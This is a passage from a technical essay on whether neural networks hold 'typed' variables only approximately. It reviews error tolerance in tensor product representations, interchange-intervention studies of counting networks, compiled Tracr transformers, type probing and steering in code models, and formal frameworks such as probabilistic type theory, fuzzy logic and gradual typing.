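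To recover the filler of role $i$, the network applies an unbinding vector $u_i$, which gives 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others. The result is slightly wrong, so the network replaces it with the nearest filler in a learned list. Unbinding can enlarge the error by a factor of at most the length of $u_i$. If any two fillers are at least $\Delta$ apart, the nearest one is therefore correct whenever

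$$\epsilon \lVert u_i \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

The error a structure can tolerate depends on how well its roles and fillers are separated. If two roles have unit vectors at right angles and the fillers are at least 1 apart, the state can be off by up to 0.5. If the role vectors are only 10 degrees apart, the unbinding vectors are almost six times as long, and the tolerance falls to about 0.09.

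Sun and colleagues found that training also went better when the states did not have to be exact. On the hardest of their three image collections, a standard score for how cleanly a representation separates the properties fell from 0.83 to 0.60 when they forced the states to be nearly exact. A second model, which learned to predict the properties of cars from 100 examples, explained 64 per cent of their variation from the soft vectors but only 36 per cent from the rounded ones. Rounding evidently discards useful information, at least for a model with few examples.

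Since training rewarded closeness to a tensor product, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks have this structure. Rounding alone doesn't enforce types. All roles share one list of fillers, as in GSC, so the network could assign "oblong" as a wall colour.

### How many steps can approximate types survive?

An error rate that looks small for one operation can be large for a chain of them. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the errors are independent and any error ruins the result, a chain of 50 steps is correct with probability

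$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

For a 50-step chain to be 99 per cent reliable, each step would have to be about 99.98 per cent reliable. At 87 per cent, the substitution accuracy for positions counted from the left, the chain would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

The average error rate per step can't determine how reliable an approximate type system will be over many steps, because that also depends on whether the steps fail on the same inputs. If each of 50 steps fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the chain is 99 per cent reliable when they all fail on the same inputs, but only 50 per cent reliable when no two fail on the same input.

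Many failures begin as small deviations. Rounding can remove these, as a threshold did for the chained AND neurons. Suppose the correct values are whole numbers and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without rounding, the standard deviation after 50 steps is about 0.35, and the nearest whole number is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With rounding after every step, an error occurs only if the noise in a single step exceeds 0.5, or ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

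A network can also limit errors without rounding if each step shrinks the error it receives. If every step halves the incoming error and adds at most 0.05, the total never exceeds 0.1. If every step instead increases the incoming error by a tenth and still adds at most 0.05, the bound after 50 steps is about 58.

Neither remedy corrects a value that has already crossed to the wrong side of a boundary. Rounding 0.6 gives 1 even if the correct value was 0, and the next step receives that 1 with no sign that it is wrong. The 60 per cent figure therefore still applies if the error rate after rounding is 1 per cent.

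When values of different types lie further apart than values of the same type, an error can produce the wrong value but still preserve its type. For example, if a network confuses a 4 with a 5, the next operation still receives a digit. If it confuses one player's piece with the other's, it still represents the square as occupied.

Mixing up types can be more disruptive. Smolensky and colleagues describe a question-answering network with built-in fillers and roles that sometimes gave the "Who" in "Dr. Who" a filler suited to a question word. When it did, it was five times as likely to give a wrong answer of the kind that would have suited a question word. This is only a correlation, because a confusing sentence could cause both mistakes, but it is what we would expect if the filler determined how the network processed the word.

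## Have typed variables been found inside trained networks?

To show that a network uses a typed variable, an experimenter has to change the variable and predict what the network will do next. Researchers have done this with small networks that count. In language models trained on computer code, they have read the types of program variables from activation vectors and pushed the models towards better type predictions. These experiments did not swap one type for another.

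### Reading a variable and changing it

A linear probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy of a comparison probe trained on random labels. Its maximum depends on the number of labels. With eight equally common labels, the comparison probe is right about 12.5 per cent of the time, so selectivity can be at most about 87.5 percentage points.

Even perfect selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe decodes. Suppose two neurons each encode the number of items seen so far, but later computation depends on only one. A probe on the other neuron decodes the number correctly every time, yet changing that neuron has no effect on the output.

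An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses particular variables to compute its output. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, called the source and the target, and copies part of the network's internal state from the source run into the target run. A symbolic program with the same variables predicts the output if only one of them changes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network's output matches this prediction.

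The experimenter also needs to know which part of the state to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training a rotation $Q$ of the activation space while the network's own weights stay fixed. After the rotation, the first few coordinates should hold the variable. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $D$ selects the coordinates to copy and $I$ is the identity matrix. Training adjusts $Q$ until swaps have the predicted effect, and the experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

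For example, two neurons might store a count as their sum and a second variable as their difference. If the target state is (3, 1) and the source state is (5, 5), the counts are 4 and 10 and the differences are 2 and 0. Changing only the count requires a swap along the rotated axes, the sum and the difference. The result has a sum of 10 and a difference of 2, which is the state (6, 4). Copying only one neuron's value gives (5, 1) or (3, 5), which have the wrong sum. Copying both values gives the right sum but changes the difference to 0.

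### Networks that learned to count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used this method in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on sequences that begin with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens and a token that ends the sequence. No token in the data stands for a number. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training data to test generalisation, and analysed networks that were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

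They compared these networks with symbolic programs whose variables have definite types. The Up-Down program has a number called Count and a two-valued variable called Phase. Count rises by one with each demonstration token and falls by one with each response, and the program stops when Count reaches zero in the response phase. The Up-Up program keeps two numbers, one for demonstrations and one for responses, and stops when they are equal.

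In one example, the target sequence so far contains one demonstration, the trigger and one response, so its Count is 0 and the network should end the sequence. The source sequence contains three demonstrations and no trigger, so its Count is 3. If the researchers copy the source's Count into the target but leave Phase alone, the network should produce three more responses before it stops. To pass, it has to count down from a value that another run reached by counting up. Passing is good evidence of a shared type, because the same kind of value works in both phases.

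The table gives the IIA for two recurrent designs, GRUs and LSTMs, which read one token at a time and carry a state vector forward. One version of the task uses different tokens for the demonstration and the response, while the other uses the same token for both. "Linear map" refers to a more flexible replacement for the rotation.

| Network and tokens | Count, rotation | Demonstration count, rotation | Count, linear map | Demonstration count, linear map |
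|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| GRU, same | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, different | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| LSTM, same | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

The Phase scores were within a percentage point of the Count scores. So when the tokens differed, both designs closely matched the Up-Down program, and the results with the rotation clearly supported it over Up-Up.

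The GRUs that used one token for both purposes were equally good at the task but fitted neither program under a rotation. Grant and colleagues plotted one of these networks' states along the two directions in which the states varied most. During the demonstrations, the state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped to the start of a parallel line and continued in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the quantity. The network seems to cross a fixed distance in the required number of steps rather than count down. Increment-Up, a program written to describe this pattern, still reached only 58 per cent with a rotation.

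### Why the flexible map fits

Because a rotation keeps all axes at right angles, it can swap Count cleanly only if the network stores Count at right angles to everything else that affects the output. Superposition is a reason to doubt that networks always do this. Among GRUs trained with different tokens, wider ones tended to have higher IIA, and Grant and colleagues speculate that two variables are more likely to lie at right angles when there are more dimensions.

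Their flexible alternative is an invertible linear map with an added constant, which allows the directions for Count and Phase to overlap. With this map, the IIA for Count in the same-token GRUs rose from 37 to 99 per cent. The researchers do not conclude that these GRUs have distinct Count and Phase variables like those in the different-token GRUs. When an experimenter recovers such variables from the state, changes them and maps the result back, the network behaves as predicted.

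However, the linear map also fits the Up-Up program, with an IIA of at least 92 per cent in every case. Grant and colleagues suggest that this is because Count is the difference between the Up-Up program's two numbers.

Suppose a network stores the number of demonstrations $d$ and the number of responses $r$. A linear map can turn $(d, r)$ into $(d - r,\ r)$. If the target has $d = 5$ and $r = 2$, three responses remain, and if the source has $d = 7$ and $r = 6$, one remains. Copying the difference from the source into the target gives $(1, 2)$, which maps back to $d = 3$ and $r = 2$. The network then produces one more response, as the Up-Down program predicts, even though it stores two separate counts. Similarly, a network that stores the difference can match the predictions of a program with two separate counts, provided that its state also records the number of responses.

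Two programs with different variables account for the same interventions, so the interventions don't determine which variables the network uses. The difference between the programs is partly a choice of coordinates. Both have whole numbers and a two-valued phase, so the evidence that the network handles these kinds of value is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of variables.

The linear map can't fit every program equally well. On Increment-Up, its IIA was 72 per cent for a different-token GRU and 89 per cent for a same-token one. Yet Increment-Up, the program suggested by the plotted states, scored lower than Up-Down on the same network. So the program with the highest IIA may not be the best description of how a network works.

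Limiting the size of the swap makes the test more sensitive. When the researchers let the linear map copy only one dimension, the different-token GRUs scored 94 per cent for Count, 83 for the response count and 76 for the demonstration count. In the LSTMs, however, all three scores stayed between 91 and 95 per cent, so the restriction didn't distinguish the programs there.

### Counts that blur

The swaps failed more often when the numbers were large and when the source and target counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables "graded" or "symbol-like". In an ordinary program, replacing 3 with 17 is no harder than replacing 3 with 4. People show similar effects in many number tasks. For example, they compare two numbers more slowly when the numbers are close together or large.

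The cause of the errors is uncertain. A sequence with 20 demonstrations also passes through every smaller count, so the network is trained more on small numbers. The data used to train the rotation had the same imbalance, so part of the gradedness may come from the fitted rotation rather than the network. The researchers didn't separate the two.

A count of 16 that behaves like 15 has the wrong value but the right type, so these errors don't show that a state is only partly a count. IIA can't distinguish them from type errors, because a trial fails whether the network produces one response too many or nonsense. Recording how far each answer was from the prediction would show whether the network still treated the swapped value as a number.

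In one LSTM with 20 neurons, a one-dimensional linear map showed Count changing in nearly whole-number steps. Phase stayed near −1 during the demonstrations and became positive after the trigger, but during the response its value also shifted with Count. This resembles interference between overlapping features. Phase still had two well-separated ranges, so one could read it as a yes-or-no variable.

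Two neurons in this LSTM visibly tracked the count and might be mistaken for the variable itself. When the researchers copied both neurons' values from one run to another, the IIA was only 0.399, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. With the one-dimensional linear map, which draws on all 20 neurons, the IIA for Count was about 0.83.

### The same task without a running count

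Transformers with two layers solved the task differently. When Grant and colleagues tried to swap a running Count in them, the IIA was only 11 to 13 per cent. When they then replaced the whole state at one position after the first layer, the network continued the original sequence unchanged in about 96 per cent of trials. This state therefore can't have held the count the network needed.

The reason is that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that moves information between token positions. If each new count depends on the previous one, each attention layer can carry the count forward by only one step, so two layers can't count to 20 this way. The researchers prove a general version of this limit.

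The transformers instead appear to recompute the whole sum at every step. Each demonstration token contributes +1, each response contributes −1, and the network stops when the total reaches zero. Swapping a token's contribution gave an IIA of 80 per cent in one transformer design. The IIA rose to 94 per cent when the researchers trained the networks on sequences with blank tokens, which stopped the networks from relying on position. In a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified version, adding contributions inside the attention calculation always changed the stopping point as predicted.

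A recurrent network and a transformer can thus produce the same outputs with different typed variables, so we can't infer a network's types from the task it performs. The recurrent networks have a number that changes over time, while the transformers have a fixed contribution for each token. These results also don't show that large language models lack running counts, because such models have many more layers and can write intermediate results into their own text.

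### What compression does to known types

In trained networks, nobody knows the correct variables in advance. *Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes Tracr, a tool that avoids this problem by converting a human-written program into transformer weights. The programmer marks each variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, and a numerical variable is stored as a magnitude along a single dimension. Every variable has its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, so the compiled network keeps the clear-cut types of its source program.

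Lindner and colleagues compressed such networks to make them more realistic. They trained one matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. The training objective was to match both the final output and the output of each layer of the original network.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its compiled network uses 14 dimensions but performs almost as well with 6. When the researchers compressed it to 8, the variables the calculation needs mostly kept their own dimensions. The network dropped the inputs for other letters and stored the position markers in overlapping directions. The input variable for "this token is x" and a later copy of it, which carry nearly the same information, also shared part of their space. For this program, compression mainly affected variables that were unnecessary or rarely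 active together.

Another program sorts a list of different numbers by calculating each number's target position and moving it there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original network was only about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the target position was represented. The original network had a separate dimension for each position, while the compressed one appeared to use a single dimension with a numerical value.

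Compression therefore seems to have changed the variable's type. In the categorical version, position 3 is no closer to position 4 than to position 9. In the numerical version, 3 and 4 are neighbours and 3.5 lies between them, so a small disturbance is more likely to produce the adjacent position than a distant one. A suitable linear probe could read the position in both versions, so it would not detect the change. Someone who relied on the source program would assign the wrong type to the compressed network's variable, even though the network's answers are correct.

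This was one matrix added to a hand-written program, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later collection, from 2024, of 86 programs with compiled transformers. It replaces the linear compression with training that makes swaps have the same effects in the compressed network as in the original. Such networks are useful for checking interpretability tools, but their variables survive because the training requires it.

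### Reading program types from code models

Language models that write code also process information about types. After the line `n = 30328`, a model's state may represent the fact that `n` is an integer. "Integer" is then a value of the feature "type of `n`", just as "Wednesday" is a value of the feature "day", and the state itself need not be an integer. But a model that works out the type of a result from the types of a function and its argument has something like a typing rule, which is relevant to the requirement that types compose.

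In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) looked for this information in two code models, SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). They generated 90,000 short programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of the function's name missing. Only the argument's type determines which function fits.

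The eight types were text, truth values, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. At every layer, the researchers trained linear probes on the activation vector at the gap to read the types of the argument and the result. The table gives the selectivity for the best layer on held-out data, out of a maximum of 87.5.

| Probe trained on → tested on | Argument, SantaCoder | Argument, CodeLlama | Result, SantaCoder | Result, CodeLlama |
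|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → Java | 87 | 87 | 83 | 91 |
| Java → annotated Python | 68 | 77 | 70 | 45 |
| Java → untyped Python | 64 | 73 | 15 | 4 |
| Untyped Python → untyped Python | 85 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Untyped Python → Java | 73 | 47 | 53 | 45 |

The value of 91 is above the stated maximum, so either the comparison probe did worse than chance there or the figure is a mistake.

A probe trained only on Java could usually identify argument types in untyped Python, even though the researchers chose the names and values independently for each language. The models therefore represent these types in partly the same directions for both languages. However, the task may not require much inference. In the published examples, the program assigns a value such as 30328 to the argument just before the call, and that value looks like an integer in either language.

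Result types are a better test of composition, and the probes trained on Java nearly failed on them in untyped Python, with selectivities of 15 and 4. One likely reason is that the Java programs declare the type. The published example has `int y =` directly before the gap, so a probe can succeed by reading it. Untyped Python has no such declaration, so the model would have to choose the right function and infer its return type.

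Probes trained on untyped Python did better, at 40 and 44, but even this is weak evidence of a typing rule. Suppose a probe could read the result types of both functions but had to guess which function the program calls. If the two result types are independent and all eight are equally common, it would be right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.56$$

That is a selectivity of about 44. Other probes, trained to identify the correct function in untyped Python, reached only 4 and 12 out of a possible 50. The states may therefore represent what each function returns but not the type that results from this particular call.

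### Misleading names and confused types

A type checker ignores the names that programmers choose. To test whether the models do too, Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables and functions names that suggest the wrong type, such as calling a piece of text `var_int`. For argument types in untyped Python, selectivity fell from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama. The largest drop, from 77 to 36, was in CodeLlama when a probe trained on Java read argument types in annotated Python, even though the annotations were still there.

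The misleading names had a stronger effect in late layers than in middle layers, where the types were easiest to read. A type assignment may therefore be fairly reliable at one depth and much less reliable a few layers later.

When names were misleading, the probe tended to misclassify SantaCoder's states for integers as floating-point numbers, and CodeLlama's states for floating-point numbers as integers. Text stayed comparatively distinct. In untyped Python, the probes often identified lists correctly but misclassified the type of their elements. A coarse classification into numbers, text and lists might therefore hold where the finer one fails. Confusing integers with floating-point numbers is also often harmless because of type coercion.

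Gorgone and Carcassi fixed the list of eight types in advance, and a probe with eight labels always returns one of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models divide values in some other way, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours". They also point out that they made no causal test. A model might represent a type and still ignore it when writing code. They cite Mündler and colleagues (2025), who found that failed type checks cause nearly 94 per cent of compilation errors in TypeScript code that models generate.

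### Steering a model towards the right type

Lucchetti and Guha (2025) provide causal evidence on type prediction in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They studied five models on Python and TypeScript, where type annotations are optional. They gave each model a program with one annotation missing and had it predict that annotation.

The researchers started with real programs for which a model predicted the right type. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the model made a mistake. These edits don't change what the program does. In one case, renaming a variable from `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values.

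For each layer, they computed a steering vector from $N$ such pairs of programs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation vector for the original program and $h_i^{-}$ is the one for the edited program, both taken just before the model writes the type. Adding these vectors to five neighbouring layers corrected 50 to 60 per cent of the errors on new TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, and up to 80 per cent when the edits had only renamed types. Random vectors did much worse, and showing the model two solved examples in the prompt almost always did much worse too.

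Vectors from Python programs also worked on TypeScript nearly as well as vectors from TypeScript itself, and vice versa, so whatever they change in the model is largely common to both languages. Because adding the vectors alters the model's answer, this is stronger evidence than a probe can give that the model uses the information they carry.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) report that the success of steering depended heavily on the edit. For the smallest model on Python, steering corrected 90 per cent of the errors caused by renaming types, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector. It corrected 24 per cent of the errors caused by renaming variables, compared with 17 per cent for the random vector. Steering helped least with variable renaming, the kind of misleading cue that also disturbed the probes in *TypeProbe*.

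Lucchetti and Guha average over programs with many different missing types, so the vectors don't stand for particular types. The same vector helps the model write `str` (text) in one program and `dict` in another. They conclude that it pushes the model towards a mechanism for predicting types. On this account, the information about the specific type comes from the rest of the model's state, and the experiment doesn't show how the model stores it.

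Steering also failed to make answers more precise. TypeScript has a type called `any`, which accepts every value, so a model that writes `any` can avoid a type error without identifying the type. Steering was less likely to replace a wrong answer with the expected one when the wrong answer passed the type checker this way. Across models and kinds of edit, the correlation between steering accuracy and the share of wrong answers that passed the checker was −0.69.

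An interchange intervention on the specific type would be a more direct test. An experimenter could copy the relevant part of the model's state from a program whose missing type is text into one whose missing type is an integer. If the model has a typed variable, it should then fill in text as the type and also choose functions that accept text. Neither *TypeProbe* nor the steering experiments included this swap. The newest models tested, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Llama 3.2, date from 2024, and none has more than 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that programmers now use.

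## Which formal systems allow types to hold only approximately?

Linguists, logicians and programming-language researchers have developed formal systems that can give a weaker answer than yes or no when asked whether something has a given type, and each suits a different problem. Noise and missing context can make a state's type uncertain, and a probability can express that uncertainty. A concept may have no sharp boundary, which calls for degrees of membership. Nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so a type system for a network would have to leave part of the state unchecked.

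### Types that classify situations

Type Theory with Records (TTR) is the linguist Robin Cooper's theory of how people classify what they perceive. An object of type $T$ is called a witness of $T$. Cooper's type for situations in which a boy hugs a dog has five fields, shown here with one record of that type.

| Label | Required type | Content of the record |
|---|---|---|
| x | Individual | Sam |
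| c-boy | boy(x) | A situation that shows Sam is a boy |
| y | Individual | Fido |
| c-dog | dog(y) | A situation that shows Fido is a dog |
| e | hug(x, y) | An event in which Sam hugs Fido |

A record has the type if every required field contains a witness of the right type. Some of these types depend on other fields. If x is Sam, for example, the field c-boy must contain evidence that Sam is a boy. Extra fields are allowed, so a record that also gives the place of the hug still has the type. This makes subtyping simple, because "running dog" is a subtype of "dog" if it has all the fields of "dog" and one more.

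### Adding a probability

Plain TTR still gives yes-or-no answers. Cooper, Dobnik and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Type Theory and Natural Language Semantics*, replace them with judgements of the form

$$p(s : T) = r$$

where $r$ is how likely someone thinks it is that situation $s$ has type $T$. They argue that yes-or-no types can't represent the gradation in people's judgements about meaning and are hard to learn from examples.

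In their version, a learner stores past judgements and uses them to classify new situations. Suppose the learner has seen five situations and judged each 0.7 likely to contain a boy. In three of them, the learner also judged that a boy was smiling, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The estimated probability that someone smiles, given that he is a boy, is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5}{5 \times 0.7} = \frac{1.7}{3.5} \approx 0.486$$

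This is like dividing the number of smiling boys by the number of boys, except that an uncertain sighting counts as less than one. If the learner judges a new situation 0.9 likely to contain a boy, the classifier multiplies that by the ratio and gets about 0.44. This is strictly the probability of a smiling boy, since it leaves out the chance that the person is smiling but isn't a boy.

The list of types and the structure of records stay definite. Only classification is uncertain, and not in every case. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the probability of something being an individual should always be 1, since this is a matter of definition, and a record that lacks a required field has the type with probability 0. A network whose states have definite types obscured by interference would fit this description well.

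Two types can be combined into one, but their probabilities alone don't determine the probability of the combined type. If a state is an animal with probability 0.7 and moving with probability 0.6, the probability that it is a moving animal could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how often the two go together. Cooper and colleagues first work out the type of the whole sentence from its words, as in ordinary TTR, and then ask how probable it is that a situation of that type exists. They don't try to compute this probability from the probabilities of the sentence's parts alone.

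Rules with exceptions also cause difficulty. A function that pairs flashes of lightning with claps of thunder has the type Lightning → Thunder only if every pair fits. If there are four pairs and all certainly fit, the probability that the function has this type is 1, but if one flash is certainly followed by silence, the probability is 0. Uncertain pairs lower it gradually, so if each of 500 independent pairs fits with probability 0.99, the function has the type with a probability of less than 1 per cent. A network component that is right 99 per cent of the time would therefore almost certainly lack a function type. A better description would give the probability that the component's output has the right type when its input does, which stays at 0.99 however many inputs there are.

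### Cooper's types as firing patterns

Cooper's 2019 proposal for storing such types in the brain uses simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent at each time step. Representing "a hugs b" takes three steps. First, the neuron for "hug" fires together with a neuron that marks the relation. Then the neuron for a fires with a marker for the first argument, and finally the neuron for b fires with a marker for the second. In "b hugs a", a and b swap markers. Another neuron stays active throughout, marking the three steps as belonging together.

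The same method works for nested structures. In "c believes that a hugs b", the whole pattern for the hug occurs while the second-argument marker for "believes" is active. Deeper nesting needs more markers but can reuse the neurons for a, b and "hug".

Cooper built a Python program that translates TTR types into such patterns. A type with two fields, one for an individual and one for evidence that it is a dog, needs at least 18 neurons and 12 time steps. He also built a virtual sheep that learns from pleasure and pain. It had to discover that grass is for eating and water is for drinking, but that a swamp, which counts as both, makes it ill. The sheep survived for about 10 actions when it acted at random and 15 to 20 when it learned about grass and water separately. When it could also learn about the combination, it seemed able to survive indefinitely with some luck.

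The sheep's types were single neurons, much simpler than the patterns for hugging and believing. Cooper did not build a way to recognise a boy or a dog from perception, and he calls the project "neuroscience fiction". The types the project represents are also fully crisp.

### Compressing types into vectors

Larsson, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *TTR at the SPA*, use vectors instead. They adopt the semantic pointers of Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist. A semantic pointer is a vector that compresses a more detailed representation and can be used to recover it approximately. Each basic type gets such a vector, $\mathbf{T}$. Perceiving a situation $s$ produces another, $\kappa(s)$, and the perceiver judges that $s$ has type $T$ if

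$$\kappa(s) \cdot \mathbf{T} \approx 1$$

with both vectors scaled to length one. This is a form of approximate typing, although the formula doesn't specify how close to 1 is close enough.

To represent a record type, Larsson and colleagues bind each label to its type and add up the results, much as a tensor product representation binds roles to fillers. The difference is the binding operation, circular convolution:

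$$(\mathbf{a} \circledast \mathbf{b})_j = \sum_k a_{j-k}\, b_k$$

where the positions wrap around at the end of the vector. The tensor product of two vectors of 64 numbers has 4,096 entries. Circular convolution adds these up in groups, so the result has only 64. Records can then be nested without growing, but some information is lost:

- **Accuracy:** Unbinding returns only an approximate copy. In a simulation with a type stored under four nested labels, the correct type was still recognisable, but the match was worse than for a direct query.
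- **Labels:** A program can list the labels in an ordinary record type. With a compressed vector, it has to test every label that might be there.
- **Nesting order:** Circular convolution gives the same result in any order. The vector for "my teacher's mother is a doctor" can therefore be the same as the one for "my mother's teacher is a doctor", if the nested labels are all that distinguishes them.
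- **Subtypes:** Larsson and colleagues first tried to test whether $T_1$ is a subtype of $T_2$ by checking whether $\mathbf{T}_1 + \mathbf{T}_2$ is close to $\mathbf{T}_1$. But the sum of two vectors of length one lies halfway between them, so it is equally close to both. The test can't tell whether running dogs are a kind of dog or dogs a kind of running dog.

They suggest replacing the sum with the larger of the two numbers at each position, but say that this needs more work. Their simulations cover storing and retrieving basic types and following labels through nested types. They only sketch functions, and they leave records themselves and the recognition of events, such as a boy hugging a dog, for later. Neither this project nor Cooper's included a search for TTR types in a network trained for another purpose.

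### Uncertain types and borderline types

A coat in a closed wardrobe may be blue with probability 0.5. The probability describes someone's uncertainty about a definite fact, which they can settle by opening the wardrobe. A turquoise coat in plain view may instead be blue to degree 0.5. Looking harder won't settle whether it is blue, because the degree implies that there is no definite yes-or-no fact to find out.

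Cooper and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe a sentence with probability $p$ as true "to degree p", but their calculations follow the rules of probability.

This distinction could be tested in networks by adding context. If a state's type is uncertain, more context should usually move it towards one type, as happened with "May" in Gemma. If "lurch" is only partly a jumping word, its state should stay between the types even when the context is clear.

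Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, assigns each object a degree of membership in a set, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Description logics, which are formal languages for sorting things into categories, also have fuzzy versions. In an example from *Reasoning with Very Expressive Fuzzy Description Logics* (2011), Tom belongs to the category of tall people to degree 0.8.

Despite its name, fuzzy type theory gives every expression one definite type and lets only the truth of statements vary by degree. For example, "tall" is definitely a property of individuals, even if "Tom is tall" is only 0.8 true. Graded membership in the types themselves requires treating each type as a fuzzy set, as fuzzy description logics do with categories.

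Many fuzzy systems compute the degree of a combination from the degrees of its parts, which probability can't do. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) calls this the truth-functional approach. If a state is an animal to degree 0.7 and moving to degree 0.6, one common rule takes the smaller number, 0.6, as the degree to which it is a moving animal. Another, from Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, adds the two numbers and subtracts 1, which gives 0.3. The degrees don't determine which rule is right. For a network, that would depend on how later layers respond to the combination.

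Fuzzy logic is also one answer to the sorites paradox. If 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) explains that fuzzy logic treats the grain-removal rule as slightly less than fully true, so the conclusion gets weaker with every step. If the rule is true to degree 0.9999, Łukasiewicz's logic guarantees the conclusion only to degree 0.5 after 5,000 steps. In the same logic, a typing rule that holds to degree 0.99 would guarantee nothing after 100 steps.

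The same paper records the objection that degrees only move the false precision elsewhere. Someone who denies a sharp line between heaps and non-heaps now has to accept that something is a heap to degree 0.63 and not 0.64. A precise number is easy to get in activation space. *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* (2016) describes the idea that membership depends on similarity to a prototype, so an analyst could use a state's similarity to the average "animal" vector as its degree of membership. But every vector has some similarity to that average, whether or not later layers respond to it. The number would measure where the state lies, and using it as a degree of membership would need separate evidence.

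### Leaving part of a program unchecked

Gradual typing addresses incomplete knowledge of types, not degrees, despite its name. *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006) adds an unknown type, written "?", to an ordinary type system. For example, a pair of type (number, ?) has a number first and a value of unspecified type second.

Suppose a programmer passes the value "true" to a function that adds 1 to its input. If the programmer has declared the input to be a number, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. Without that declaration, the input has type "?", so the type checker accepts the program and a run-time check catches the mistake.

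The checker compares types by consistency, which requires only their known parts to match. "Number" is consistent with the unknown type "?", and "?" is consistent with "truth value", but "number" is not consistent with "truth value". If consistency were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other, and the checker could never reject anything. Siek and Taha prove that a program, if it finishes, either returns a value of the expected type or reports a failed check. Each value still has a definite type at run time, even if nobody declared it.

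Gradual typing is a natural model for a partly understood network. A researcher could assign types to the part of OthelloGPT's state that represents the 64 squares of the board and mark the rest as unknown. But gradual typing is safe because the program checks values when they pass from an untyped part to a typed one, and a trained network has no such checks. If an unexplained component overwrites the part that represents a square, the next layer processes the new values without raising an error.

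### What an approximate type assignment must deliver

Clusters alone are weak evidence of types, because a clustering algorithm will divide even random points into groups. An approximate type assignment needs to support claims that could turn out to be false.

A claim that a type holds approximately should state how often the type fails, on which inputs and by what test. For example, a researcher might claim that on unseen news articles, swapping one weekday for another in layer 12 produces the expected output in at least 98 per cent of trials.

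The type assignment should also predict which combinations fail. With five types and a two-input operation, it has to separate the 25 ordered pairs of types into those that work and those that don't. A penalty on ill-typed structures, as in gradient symbolic computation, could be enough if it predicts how much rarer those structures should be. If weekdays and temperatures form separate clusters but later layers accept either one in the same place, the clusters aren't types for that operation.

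Finally, errors have to stay within a stated limit as operations follow one another, and programming languages can track this with types. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (2018) describes Graded Fuzz, a language in which the type of a random computation carries a grade. When one computation feeds into another, the typing rule combines their grades into a grade for the whole. If the grades were upper limits on failure rates, combined by addition, a step with a limit of 1 per cent followed by one with a limit of 2 per cent would have a combined limit of 3 per cent, even if the failures were not independent.

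Membership in a type is still yes-or-no in such a system, because the type includes the tolerance for error and a computation either stays within it or doesn't. However, the error limit for a chain of computations is valid only if each step's limit holds for the inputs that step receives from the one before. A failure rate measured on ordinary network states may not apply to states that an earlier operation has distorted.

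### Borrowed vocabulary or a useful abstraction?

A sceptic could say that approximate types are just statistics. If a state doesn't fit a type, the analyst can lower the probability that it belongs, give it a smaller degree of membership or mark it as unknown. With enough of these adjustments, the scheme fits any network. An ordinary type checker guarantees something about every input a program might receive, whereas an interpretability researcher has only a success rate on a sample and could report it without mentioning types.

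This is a good argument against type assignments that make no risky predictions, but it shouldn't rule out every discrete description with a tolerance, because engineers describe digital circuits this way. In TTL, a classic family of 5-volt chips, a component sends at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The receiving component accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2.0 volts as a 1, so noise of up to 0.4 volts on the wire does no harm. The receiving component then sends out a clean signal of its own, which keeps the noise from building up from one component to the next.

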